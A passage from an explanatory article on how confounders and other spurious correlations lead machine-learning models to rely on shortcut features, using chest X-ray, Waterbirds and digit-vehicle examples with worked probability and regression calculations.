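# Confounding variables in machine learning: how hidden common causes distort what a model learns

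## What is a confounder, and what other things produce misleading correlations?

A confounding variable, or confounder, is a variable that causally influences two others, so that the two vary together even though neither affects the other. In statistics, confounders distort estimates of cause and effect. In machine learning, they make irrelevant details useful for prediction, and a trained model may come to rely on those details. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that picked up on a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different spots, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. The token's position therefore helps predict pneumonia, although it has nothing to do with the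 patient's lungs, and it stops helping when the X-rays come from a hospital that places the token differently.

### Learning from labelled examples

Most systems with this problem are trained by supervised learning. The developer collects examples, each pairing an input (an X-ray, a photograph, a film review) with a label, the answer the model should give (for the X-ray, pneumonia or no pneumonia). A model is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turns an input into a guess at the label. A loss function scores each guess, giving close to zero for a confident right answer and a large number for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the average loss over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss. The developer holds back some examples as test data and measures the model's accuracy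 on those. Developers usually assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same population, called the training distribution.

Training does not take into account why an input goes with a label. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that a model can learn any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not it is causally linked to the label. Testing does not reveal whether the link is causal either, because the same feature also lowers the loss on the test data.

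### The common cause

In cold countries, burglaries and ice-cream sales rise and fall together over the year because warm weather increases both, not because ice cream leads people to burgle houses. Burglaries increase in warm weather perhaps because people go out and leave windows open.

This is easier to handle with a causal graph, which has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Temperature has an arrow to ice cream and another to burglaries, and no arrow connects ice cream and burglaries directly. They are still connected by a path that runs backwards along the arrow to temperature and then forwards along the arrow to burglaries. This is called a backdoor path because it begins with an arrow pointing *into* the starting variable. The path makes ice cream and burglaries correlated, but it carries no causal influence from one to the other. Comparing only days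 of equal temperature closes the path. If temperature was the only common cause, ice cream then no longer helps predict burglaries.

There is a compact way to write down what has gone wrong, which Paul and colleagues use in their definition:

p(Y | X = x) ≠ p(Y | do(X = x))

The probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x can differ from the probability of Y if somebody set X to x. For example, burglaries are frequent on days when ice cream sells well, but they would not become frequent if the city handed out free ice cream in January.

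In machine learning, an input feature takes the place of ice cream and the label takes the place of burglaries. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, define confounding as the case where an unobserved variable influences both an input feature and the target. Confounders can also be observed, as when the file includes the hospital's name, but hidden ones are harder to deal with. They mention a well-known example, a classifier for telling horses from cars, whose training pictures carried a photographer's watermark more often in one class than in the other. The common cause is probably the photographer, who likes to photograph horses and stamps every picture. The backdoor path runs from the watermark back to the photographer and from there to the horse, and erasing the watermark would not change which of the two the picture shows.

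The hospital example fits the definition a bit more loosely, because a hospital usually doesn't cause its patients' pneumonia. "Hospital" stands in for whatever brings sicker people to one building than to another, such as the age of the local population or the size of the intensive-care unit. Confounders in real data are often stand-ins of this kind.

### A wrong estimate, or a good prediction

If a scientist estimates how much ice cream contributes to burglary without accounting for temperature, the estimate will be wrong even for the data that produced it, and more data of the same sort will only make the wrong number more precise. A police force that only wants to forecast burglaries can still use ice-cream sales, which predict burglaries fairly well because temperature, the confounder, affects both. The forecast becomes unreliable only when something changes, for instance when a supermarket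 chain starts a winter ice-cream promotion.

Bell and Wang give an example of a correlation that a statistician would call spurious but that is unlikely to change. The phase of the moon drives both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness and tides correlate without either causing the other. A model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well, both now and in a hundred years. A common cause is therefore a problem for prediction only when the relation it creates is unstable.

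The intended concept is what the designer wants the model to recognise or judge, such as signs of pneumonia in the lung. A core feature is a property of the input that reflects the intended concept and keeps its relation to the label in new settings, such as the shadow an infection leaves on the image of the lung. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change elsewhere, such as the metal token. In a common example, which Bell and Wang also discuss, a model must tell cows from camels. The animal's shape is a core feature and the background is a shortcut, since people mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify a cow on sand as a camel.

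An environment is a source of data, such as one hospital, with its own relation between shortcut and label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) construct environments by hand in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. A hidden coin flip influences the label of each text, and they insert a word into the text to indicate the result of the flip. The word matches the flip 99% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other. In the test environment, it always indicates the opposite result. The coin's influence on the label is the same in all three environments, and only the word's reliability varies.

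Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data the model is later used on. Some shifts are fairly harmless. If a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, but any given X-ray is as likely as before to indicate pneumonia, a model that estimated those probabilities correctly will still be correct. A shift in a hidden confounder is worse. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that it can change the mix of inputs, the frequency of the labels and the probability of a label given the input, all at once. The joint distribution of inputs and labels for each value of the confounder stays the same, but a developer who has no record of the confounder can't use that.

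Clark and colleagues measured how much a model's performance can drop when the setting changes. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same 80/20 pattern, 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, and 0.86 on pictures without any watermark. Networks trained on the half-and-half pictures scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. So training with the 80/20 pattern raised the score by about 0.03 on pictures with that pattern and lowered it by about 0.10 on the half-and-half pictures. In a second experiment, the researchers darkened half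 of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, and the drop was much larger, from 0.97 to 0.64.

Restricting a model to features that cause the label may make it perform worse. Reddy and colleagues cite a benchmark of 16 real tabular datasets on which models given every available variable beat models restricted to plausible causes, both on familiar data and in new settings. Their explanation is that a non-causal variable can carry information about a hidden confounder, which partly reveals the confounder to the model and reduces its errors. A non-causal feature is therefore not necessarily a shortcut, and only shortcuts imply a risk when the setting changes.

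### Correlations without a common cause

A misleading correlation can also arise by coincidence, by selection, or because the label causes the feature. These can look just like confounding in a table of data, but they behave differently and need different remedies.

The simplest source of misleading correlations is coincidence. In a set of ten photographs, some of dogs and some of cats, a feature as random as a coin flip has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label every time. But photographs have many features, and among 10,000 independent random ones, about ten will match perfectly. Bell and Wang give the example of a small sample in which air pollution appears to follow the phase of the moon, until a new sample corrects it. Fresh data from the same source make a coincidence go away, so an ordinary test set will usually expose it, but a correlation that comes from a confounder persists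 however much data one collects from that source.

Selection occurs when both the feature and the label affect which cases enter the data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but among horror films only the excellent ones do. Suppose there are 100 films of each genre, half of each are good, and the dataset includes all the romantic comedies but only the 50 good horror films. Every horror film in the data is then good, compared with half of the romantic comedies, although genre and quality were unrelated in the original 200 films. A model trained on this data will rate bad horror films much too highly.

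In the causal graph, genre and quality both have arrows pointing to "gets into the dataset". A variable where two arrows meet is called a collider. Looking only at the films that got in holds this collider fixed, which creates a correlation between genre and quality, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes one. Collecting more films under the same rule won't remove this correlation.

The label can also produce the feature directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the standard datasets, paid workers wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label, and when asked for a contradiction, they tended to use words like "never" and "nobody". The label influenced the choice of words,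 so no backdoor path is involved. Of the 206,175 sentence pairs in the paper's training set, only 1,521 combine a negation word with a second sentence that follows from the first. A model can therefore label many pairs correctly by looking for words like "never", but text that wasn't written to fit a label may not have this pattern.

A feature that the label causes can still be a legitimate one for a model to use, however. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, and the model should use that shadow. Paul and colleagues describe a clearer case, Steve Horvath's age predictor, which estimates a person's age from chemical marks on the DNA. Ageing changes these marks, which have no effect on the person's date of birth. The predictor has nonetheless performed very well on groups of people outside its training data, though less well for some ethnicities absent from that data. By contrast, "never"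 is a shortcut because its link to the label depends on one particular way of collecting sentences.

Telling these sources apart often depends on knowing how the data were produced. Veitch and colleagues give two examples from product reviews. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also give more "helpful" votes, then the type of product confounds the relationship between a review's tone and its helpfulness. If a website displays only reviews that are either cheerful or helpful, that is selection. Both would leave a correlation between tone and helpfulness, and you couldn't tell from the text of the reviews which had caused it.

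### How the literature uses the words

Much of the literature doesn't distinguish between these things. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for the same problem. (Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from the people around it.) Many papers use "confounder" to mean the watermark rather than the photographer.

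The meaning of "spurious" has also drifted. In statistics, it means non-causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) framed spuriousness in causal terms. The most common objection, raised in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold in new data, while 104 papers objected that it is irrelevant to the task. Those judgements depend on what a model is for, so two developers with different purposes could reasonably disagree about the same correlation.

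Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving "confounder" for its causal meaning, and it has only that meaning from here on. The photographer is a confounder and the watermark is a shortcut, but a shortcut can exist without a confounder. The cat-and-dog experiment shows how easily the two terms are confused. Clark and colleagues call their 80/20 pictures "confounded", but they added the watermark according to the animal's class. By their own definition, this means the label causes the watermark, with no common cause behind both. This doesn't harm their result, since a network trained on the pictures can't detect the difference, but it would matter to someone looking for a hidden variable to measure.

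### Waterbirds

The standard example in this field is Waterbirds, an image benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull or a mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). The intended concept is the kind of bird, and the shortcut is the background.

The makers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, either ocean or lake, or else bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set they gave 95% of the waterbirds a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting numbers of training images:

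| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule gets exactly half of those images right. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image classifier, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% accuracy on the test images when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training set, but 60.0% on the worst combination.

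The makers of Waterbirds created its correlation between background and label, and chose how strong to make it. They assigned backgrounds by a rule based on the label, as was done with the watermark in the cat-and-dog pictures. Steinmann and colleagues, who use the same birds as their running example, instead describe a bird's characteristics as a common cause of habitat and label, because they determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. That is plausible for real birds, but it isn't how the benchmark's correlation arose.

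Because the makers built the correlation themselves, they could produce as many images of the rare combinations as they needed for testing. They couldn't do this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs they also used, because its correlation was already in the photographs. The task there is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images and 180 of the test images show blond men. The ordinary network's accuracy on its worst group in CelebA was 41.1%.

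## How does a hidden common cause make an irrelevant feature predictive?

The makers of Waterbirds chose how strongly background and label would correlate. When a hidden common cause links the two, nobody chooses the strength of the correlation, but a few probabilities still determine how much a model can gain from the irrelevant feature. This gain is easiest to calculate for the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives the true probability of each label given the whole input, under the training distribution. No real network matches this predictor exactly, but it has the lowest average loss that any model can reach on that distribution, so ordinary training moves models towards it. If the Bayes-optimal predictor itself relies on a shortcut, a better training algorithm won't fix the problem.

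### Using a variable the model never sees

Write x for the input, y for the label and u for the confounder. The model receives only x. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · P(u | x)

where the sum runs over all possible values of u. For the chest X-rays, let u be the hospital. The first factor is then the probability of pneumonia for a patient with this scan at a given hospital. The second is the probability that the scan came from that hospital, judging by the image alone. The best prediction is an average over hospitals, weighted by how likely each one is.

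The second factor matters even though the hospital isn't an input to the model. The model outputs a single number, and it needn't compute the two factors separately or represent "hospital" in any way. But the number will only be right if it reflects the information x contains about u. The position of the metal token changes P(u | x), and so might the sharpness of the scanner or the way the patient is lying. Each of these changes the best prediction, even if the hospital's name is deleted from the file.

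Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, start from the same formula. They prove that if every additional feature adds at least a minimum amount of new information about the confounder, then with enough features some inputs will reveal it almost with certainty. For example, suppose there are two equally common hospitals, and an image contains 100 faint clues, each pointing to the right hospital only 55% of the time, independently of the others. In a typical image, 55 clues point to the right hospital, which makes it about 7 times as likely as the wrong one. With 400 such clues, it is about 3,000 times as likely. Real images satisfy the condition less neatly because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, but they also have a great many pixels.

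### A marker that outvotes the real sign

Suppose that half of all patients come from site 1 and half from site 0. At site 1, 90% of them have the disease, and at site 0, 10% do. Every image contains a marker that shows the site, like the metal token. It also contains a core sign, such as a shadow on the lung, which matches the patient's true condition 80% of the time at both sites. (In symbols, u is 0 or 1, the marker equals u, and the core sign is independent of u given y.)

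Now take an image from site 1 that lacks the core sign. Of 1,000 patients at site 1, 900 are ill, and 180 of those lack the sign. Another 100 are healthy, and 80 of those lack it. So among the 260 patients with such an image, 180 are ill. The odds are 9 to 4 against what the core sign indicates. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the Bayes-optimal predictor:

| Marker | Core sign | Probability of disease |
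|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Present | 97% |
| Site 1 | Absent | 69% |
| Site 0 | Present | 31% |
| Site 0 | Absent | 3% |

If the model must output yes or no, the best answer always follows the marker. The core sign affects how confident the model should be, but never changes the answer. At site 1, the model classifies every patient as ill. It is right 90% of the time, but a doctor there learns nothing from it without looking at the predicted probabilities.

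The formula also gives the probability of disease when the marker is covered. An image with the core sign has a 74% chance of coming from site 1, where the probability of disease is 97%, and a 26% chance of coming from site 0, where it is 31%. The weighted average is 80%, the same as the accuracy of the core sign. When the marker is visible, it identifies the site, so no averaging is needed.

Training a classifier usually means minimizing the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. The lowest possible average log loss is 0.50 with the core sign alone, 0.33 with the marker alone and 0.25 with both. A model that ignored the marker would have at least twice the loss of the best model that used both, so training would keep pushing it to use the marker.

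The two yes-or-no rules behave very differently when the relation between site and disease changes:

| Setting | Follow the marker | Follow the core sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training (90% ill at site 1, 10% at site 0) | 90% | 80% |
| Both sites have the same share of ill patients | 50% | 80% |
| Relation reversed (10% at site 1, 90% at site 0) | 10% | 80% |

The marker outweighs the core sign in training only because it is more accurate. If technicians sometimes used the wrong token, so that the marker matched the site less than 87.5% of the time, it would match the diagnosis less than 80% of the time. The best yes-or-no prediction would then agree with the core sign whenever the two conflicted. The marker would still shift the probabilities a little, so a model trained on log loss would use it.

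Trained networks behave much as this calculation predicts. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to tell whether a handwritten digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. After ordinary training, the network was right on 87.4% of the training images, but on only 17.1% of images from a test environment where the colour matched the label 10% of the time. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing.

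A rule that used only the colour would have scored 85% in training (assuming environments of equal size) and 10% in the test, close to the network's scores. The network's extra points in training probably come from memorising some of the flipped labels. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours according to the labels, as with the watermarks on the cats and dogs, but this does not change what the network learns.

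### A weight on something that has no effect

The second example uses linear regression, where one can read off how much the model relies on each feature. Let y be a student's exam score, c the amount of studying and u the income of the parents, who may pay for tutoring. The data contain the score and the amount of studying but not the income. They also contain s, the price of the student's phone, which reflects the parents' income with some error. In suitable units,

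y = b·c + g·u + noise

s = u + error

where u has variance 1 and is independent of c, and the error has variance v. The regression that minimises the squared error gives c the weight b, which is correct. It gives s the weight

Cov(s, y) / Var(s) = g / (1 + v)

although s does not appear in the equation for y, and a more expensive phone would not change anybody's score. If the phone reflected income perfectly (v = 0), it would receive the whole weight g that belongs to income. With v = 0.25 it receives 80% of that weight, and with v = 4 it receives 20%. The weight depends on how well the shortcut stands in for the confounder and how strongly the confounder affects the label. The shortcut's own effect on the label, which is zero, does not come into it.

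More data of the same kind won't correct this. Take g = 1 and v = 0.25, and imagine a second world in which the phone itself raises the score by 0.8 per unit, income has no other effect on the score, and the scores are slightly noisier to compensate. If all the variables are normally distributed, c, s and y have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. No dataset of these three variables can therefore show which world it came from, but handing out phones would raise scores only in the second. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the general point that a model that has learned only P(Y | X) can't determine P(Y | do(X)) without additional causal knowledge, however large the model or the dataset.

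Including the phone improves predictions as long as nothing changes. With g = 1 and v = 0.25, a model that uses only studying has a mean squared error of 1, and adding the phone reduces this to 0.2. These figures exclude the noise in the scores, which affects every model equally. If a charity then hands out phones at random, with the same spread of prices as before, the error of the model that uses the phone rises to 1.8, which is higher than the error of the model that uses only studying.

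The example assumes that richer students don't study more or less than others. If the confounder also affects the core feature, it can distort that feature's weight too. Reddy and colleagues simulate several environments that differ in the average value of a hidden confounder. The outcome rises with the observed feature within each environment but falls with it in a regression on the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The weight can have the wrong sign even without extreme numbers. If y = c − 2u, and c and u both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, then regressing y on c alone gives a weight of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

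### A core feature seen through noise

In the first two examples, the confounder affects the label by a route that bypasses the core feature. In the third, the label depends only on the core feature, but a shortcut can still get the larger weight because the model's input captures the core feature imperfectly.

Let c be the true severity of an infection and let y simply equal c. The scan shows c plus noise of variance t. A common cause, say the way doctors refer the sicker patients to one hospital, gives the token's position s a correlation r with c. Both c and s have variance 1. The backdoor path now runs from the token back to the referrals, forwards to severity and on to the label. Holding the true severity fixed would close this path, but the model only has a blurred version of severity, and that closes the path only partly. The regression weights are

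weight on the shortcut = t·r / (1 + t − r²)

weight on the blurred core feature = (1 − r²) / (1 + t − r²)

With r = 0.8 they come out as follows:

| Noise variance t | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

With a perfect scan, the shortcut gets no weight. At t = 0.5, where a third of the variation in the scan is noise, the shortcut already gets more weight than the core feature. Using it reduces the mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.21. If the token later loses its connection with severity, this model's error rises to 0.64.

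Social scientists have the same problem when they control for a confounder they have measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to about zero (−0.02). Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, because only 40% of the variation in the ratings reflected actual heat. In 10,000 repetitions with these noisy ratings, ice-cream sales seemed to predict deaths "over and above" heat 92% of the time. Larger samples make this false finding more likely, because they more precisely estimate a correlation that really does remain after controlling for the ratings. As with the burglaries,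 though, ice-cream sales still help forecast deaths when only the ratings are available.

Membership of a group can also be a shortcut. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) consider students whose true knowledge fully determines their entrance exam result. The model is given only a noisy measure of that knowledge and each student's group. Even with unlimited data and the same amount of noise for everyone, the regression puts weight on the group. Suppose two groups have average knowledge of 1 and 4, and the variance within each group and the variance of the noise are both 1. The best prediction is then halfway between the student's measured knowledge and the group's average, so two students with the same knowledge but in different groups get predictions that differ by 1.5 points on average. Leaving out the group removes this difference, but the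 model then underestimates the stronger group on average and overestimates the weaker one.

A related trade-off appears when the label itself produces the shortcut. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) study a label that equals a core signal plus noise, and a shortcut that is a noisy copy of the label. In the weights that best fit the training data, each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. If the core noise has variance 1 and the shortcut noise 0.25, the core feature gets 20% of the weight and the shortcut 80%. As the core noise approaches zero, so does the weight on the shortcut.

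### Informative and redundant shortcuts

In all these examples, the shortcut is *informative*, meaning that it carries information about the label that the core feature, in the form available to the model, does not. A shortcut is *redundant* if it adds no information about the label once the core feature is known, so that P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) under the training distribution. A redundant shortcut can still correlate strongly with the label.

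Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, criticize explanations of shortcut learning for often covering only the case where the shortcut adds information about the label that the core feature lacks. If the core feature is noisy, the Bayes-optimal predictor has to use the shortcut, which is enough to explain why a model learns it. But Puli and colleagues point out that in many tasks the core feature determines the label completely. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the class whatever the background, and in CelebA, the hair determines whether the label is "blond". The best predictor for the training distribution would then ignore the background or the gender and work equally well when those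 changed, but networks trained in the ordinary way still rely on them.

An informative shortcut tends to raise the training score. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both programs use only which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much, so stretching the scale of the problem doesn't affect them, but it does change many of the numerical features the model receives. With all features, the model explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original test problems and 23% after stretching. A model restricted to features unaffected by stretching explained 45% in both cases.

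The shortcut features therefore improved the result by 40 percentage points on familiar problems and worsened it by 22 on stretched ones. But some of those 40 points could be gained without the shortcut. When Tanaka and colleagues recomputed the features from the ranking of the candidate solutions, their model explained 66% in both settings. As with the blurred scan, part of the shortcut's advantage arose because the core feature was poorly measured.

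Plain linear regression can avoid relying on a redundant shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study labels that depend only on random noise and a core feature that the model sees exactly. They measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing an example's core feature with that of an unrelated example and checking whether the output still correlates with the original label. With enough data for a unique solution and no further constraints, the output and the original label are uncorrelated on average. This changes when the developer adds a ridge penalty, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise by adding the squared size of the weights to the loss.

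In the blurred scan example, with a perfect scan (t = 0), a ridge penalty of 0.5 raises the weight on the shortcut from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the weight on the core feature from 1 to 0.53. Because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, spreading the weight over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on familiar data lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still growing with the penalty. So a developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary test data will get a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

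The amount of data also matters. A second paper by Khani and Liang, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), describes a case where the core features determine both the label and the shortcut without any noise. The regression still uses the shortcut because doing so allows a perfect fit to the training examples with smaller weights. In both cases, the shortcut is used because of how the learner chooses among possible models. For neural networks, the commonly suspected cause is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions among those that fit the data.

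In real tasks, an irrelevant feature isn't always clearly redundant or clearly informative. Ye and colleagues treat Waterbirds as a task with no core noise and 5% noise in the background, which makes the background redundant. That is right for somebody who can see the bird clearly, but some birds are small or half hidden, and a network may extract only a blurred version of what distinguishes a gull from a crow. For that network, the background is somewhat informative, as the token was with a noisy scan. Redundancy is probably better understood as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how well the model can detect the core feature.

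### Is it an error to use an informative shortcut?

Whether to let a model use the marker depends on where the model will be used. If the new cases come from the training distribution, predictions from the marker are right 90% of the time and predictions from the core sign 80%, so a developer who forbids the marker loses 10 percentage points of accuracy with no benefit. If some new patients come from places where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the marker is still more accurate overall as long as those patients make up less than a quarter of the new cases. If the relation is reversed for those patients instead, they must make up less than an eighth.

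Whether the marker rule keeps working also depends on what changes. Suppose that site 1 grows until 90% of all patients come from there, while the share of ill patients at each site stays the same. The confounder's distribution has shifted greatly, but the rule is still right 90% of the time, because the marker still identifies the site and the site still predicts the disease as well as before. The rule fails when technicians start placing the token differently, or when an outbreak changes the share of ill patients at each site.

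In the exam example, the shortcut even protects the model against some changes. If the model is used in a district where parents' income is 2 units higher, the version that uses only studying will underestimate scores by 2 points on average. The version that also uses phone prices will underestimate them by only 0.4, because phones there are more expensive too. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues also find that the model's error shrinks as it receives more stand-ins for the hidden confounder.

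Their results on real data are harder to interpret. They trained XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on public tabular benchmarks with tasks such as predicting who receives food stamps. In new settings, its average accuracy was 69.9% with only the variables that are almost certainly causes, 76.7% when they added variables that are arguably causes, and 77.0% with all variables. A simple neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from variables that may well be causes. Adding the clearly non-causal ones raised accuracy by 0.3 points for XGBoost and lowered it by 0.5 for the neural network, so these averages are weak evidence that such variables help, though they don't seem to do much harm either.

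*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the trade-off more generally. With unobserved confounders, a causal model and a model based on correlations are each optimal for different shifts. But accuracy may also be the wrong criterion. A radiologist at site 1 already knows that most patients there are ill and wants to know what this particular scan shows. If the model's 69% already includes the site's share of ill patients, and the radiologist then adjusts for that share again, the diagnosis becomes overconfident because the same information is counted twice. Relying on the marker is a mistake for this purpose, even if the two sites never change.

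## Why does a learner rely on a shortcut when the intended feature would suffice?

The best possible predictor ignores a redundant shortcut, so training a network to predict well can't explain why it uses one. The training data often fit several rules equally well, and something else must determine which one the network learns. Suppose every training picture shows either a handwritten 0 above a car (class A) or a handwritten 1 above a truck (class B). No picture shows a 0 above a truck or a 1 above a car, so a rule can assign either class to those combinations and still classify every training picture correctly. Four rules do this. One uses only the digit, and another uses only the vehicle. A third gives A unless digit and vehicle both indicate B, and the fourth gives B unless both indicate A. More pictures from the same source would fit all four rules equally well.

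Real data usually contain some exceptions to the shortcut. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background gets 240 training images wrong. But a large network can use the background for most images and memorise the 240 exceptions. Its training loss then approaches zero, just as it would if the network had learned to recognise birds.

Which of these solutions a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and loss function, and on how training updates the weights. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn some solutions over others an inductive bias. Simplicity bias is the best-known candidate for explaining shortcuts, but researchers have meant rather different things by "simple".

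### What "simple" has meant

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates the classes a model predicts. If a feature is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, the model needs only one cut. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so the model needs four cuts. The 5-slab is therefore less simple, although both features predict the label perfectly.

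Another definition of simplicity bias is based on how little of the input a model uses. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as biased if its output depends almost entirely on a few weighted sums of the input numbers, and a second model trained only on what those sums leave out also reaches high accuracy. Without the second condition, a model that ignored useless information would count as biased. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, uses the weights instead, splitting each weight matrix into components and treating the largest few as the simple features the network has learned.

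Other work calls a feature simple if the network learns it quickly, if its signal in the input is large, or if its rule has a short description. In the pictures of digits and vehicles, the digit is probably the simpler feature by all three definitions, since a linear boundary separates zeros from ones almost perfectly and the digits are bright shapes on a black background. The pictures therefore demonstrate simplicity bias well, but they are a poor way to find out which kind of simplicity matters.

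### Networks that ignored half of the picture

Shah and colleagues made these pictures by joining handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test picture with the digit from another random picture, leaving the vehicle and the label alone. About half of the pictures then had the wrong digit. A network that follows only the digit drops to 50% accuracy, while one that ignores it does as well as before. They then did the same with the vehicles. Shuffling the digits scrambled the networks' outputs, but shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect, even on how confident the networks were. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy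 when it had only the vehicles to go by.

In another of the paper's experiments, networks chose a simple feature even though it was less accurate than the alternatives, so the gap between 95.4% and 100% does not justify the bias. The data contained one feature that needed a single cut but was right only 95% of the time, and several 7-slab features that were each right 100% of the time. Fully connected networks of six sizes used only the noisy simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on test data. After the researchers removed that feature, the networks learned the 7-slabs and scored 100%. The bias therefore reduced accuracy even on data like the training data. The networks' training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature allows, so they had apparently memorised many of its errors instead of learning a rule without errors.

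Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simpler feature when the data contain one feature that needs a single cut, one 3-slab and many columns of pure noise. After training, the network's weights on the 3-slab have barely moved from their random starting values. Morwani and colleagues extend this to any number of harder features, provided that the features are independent of one another within each class. Their proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges.

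Yunis got a network to use the vehicles without adding any data or indicating which half of the picture mattered. The method trains a four-layer network until it converges, then saves the three largest components of every weight matrix. It restarts from fresh weights and removes the part of each update that lies along the saved directions. After each round, it saves three more components per matrix, so later networks must fit the same pictures in other ways.

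To test the networks, Yunis swapped the zeros and ones but kept the labels. The network from the first round then got nearly everything wrong, while swapping the vehicles did not affect its results. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles led to error rates above 70%. The network could therefore learn about vehicles from the same pictures once the easier solution was blocked, so the earlier result was not due to a lack of information in the data or to vehicles being too hard for a plain network.

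However, the later networks had largely switched from one half to the other instead of using both. Yunis attributes the switch to the loss of the digit signal as more directions became unavailable. Training error stayed near zero, but error on held-out pictures rose. The method didn't carry over to larger image networks either. On a transfer task, groups of networks trained this way scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for groups of independently trained networks. Yunis suspects that the larger networks had relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

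### Predictive features and available features

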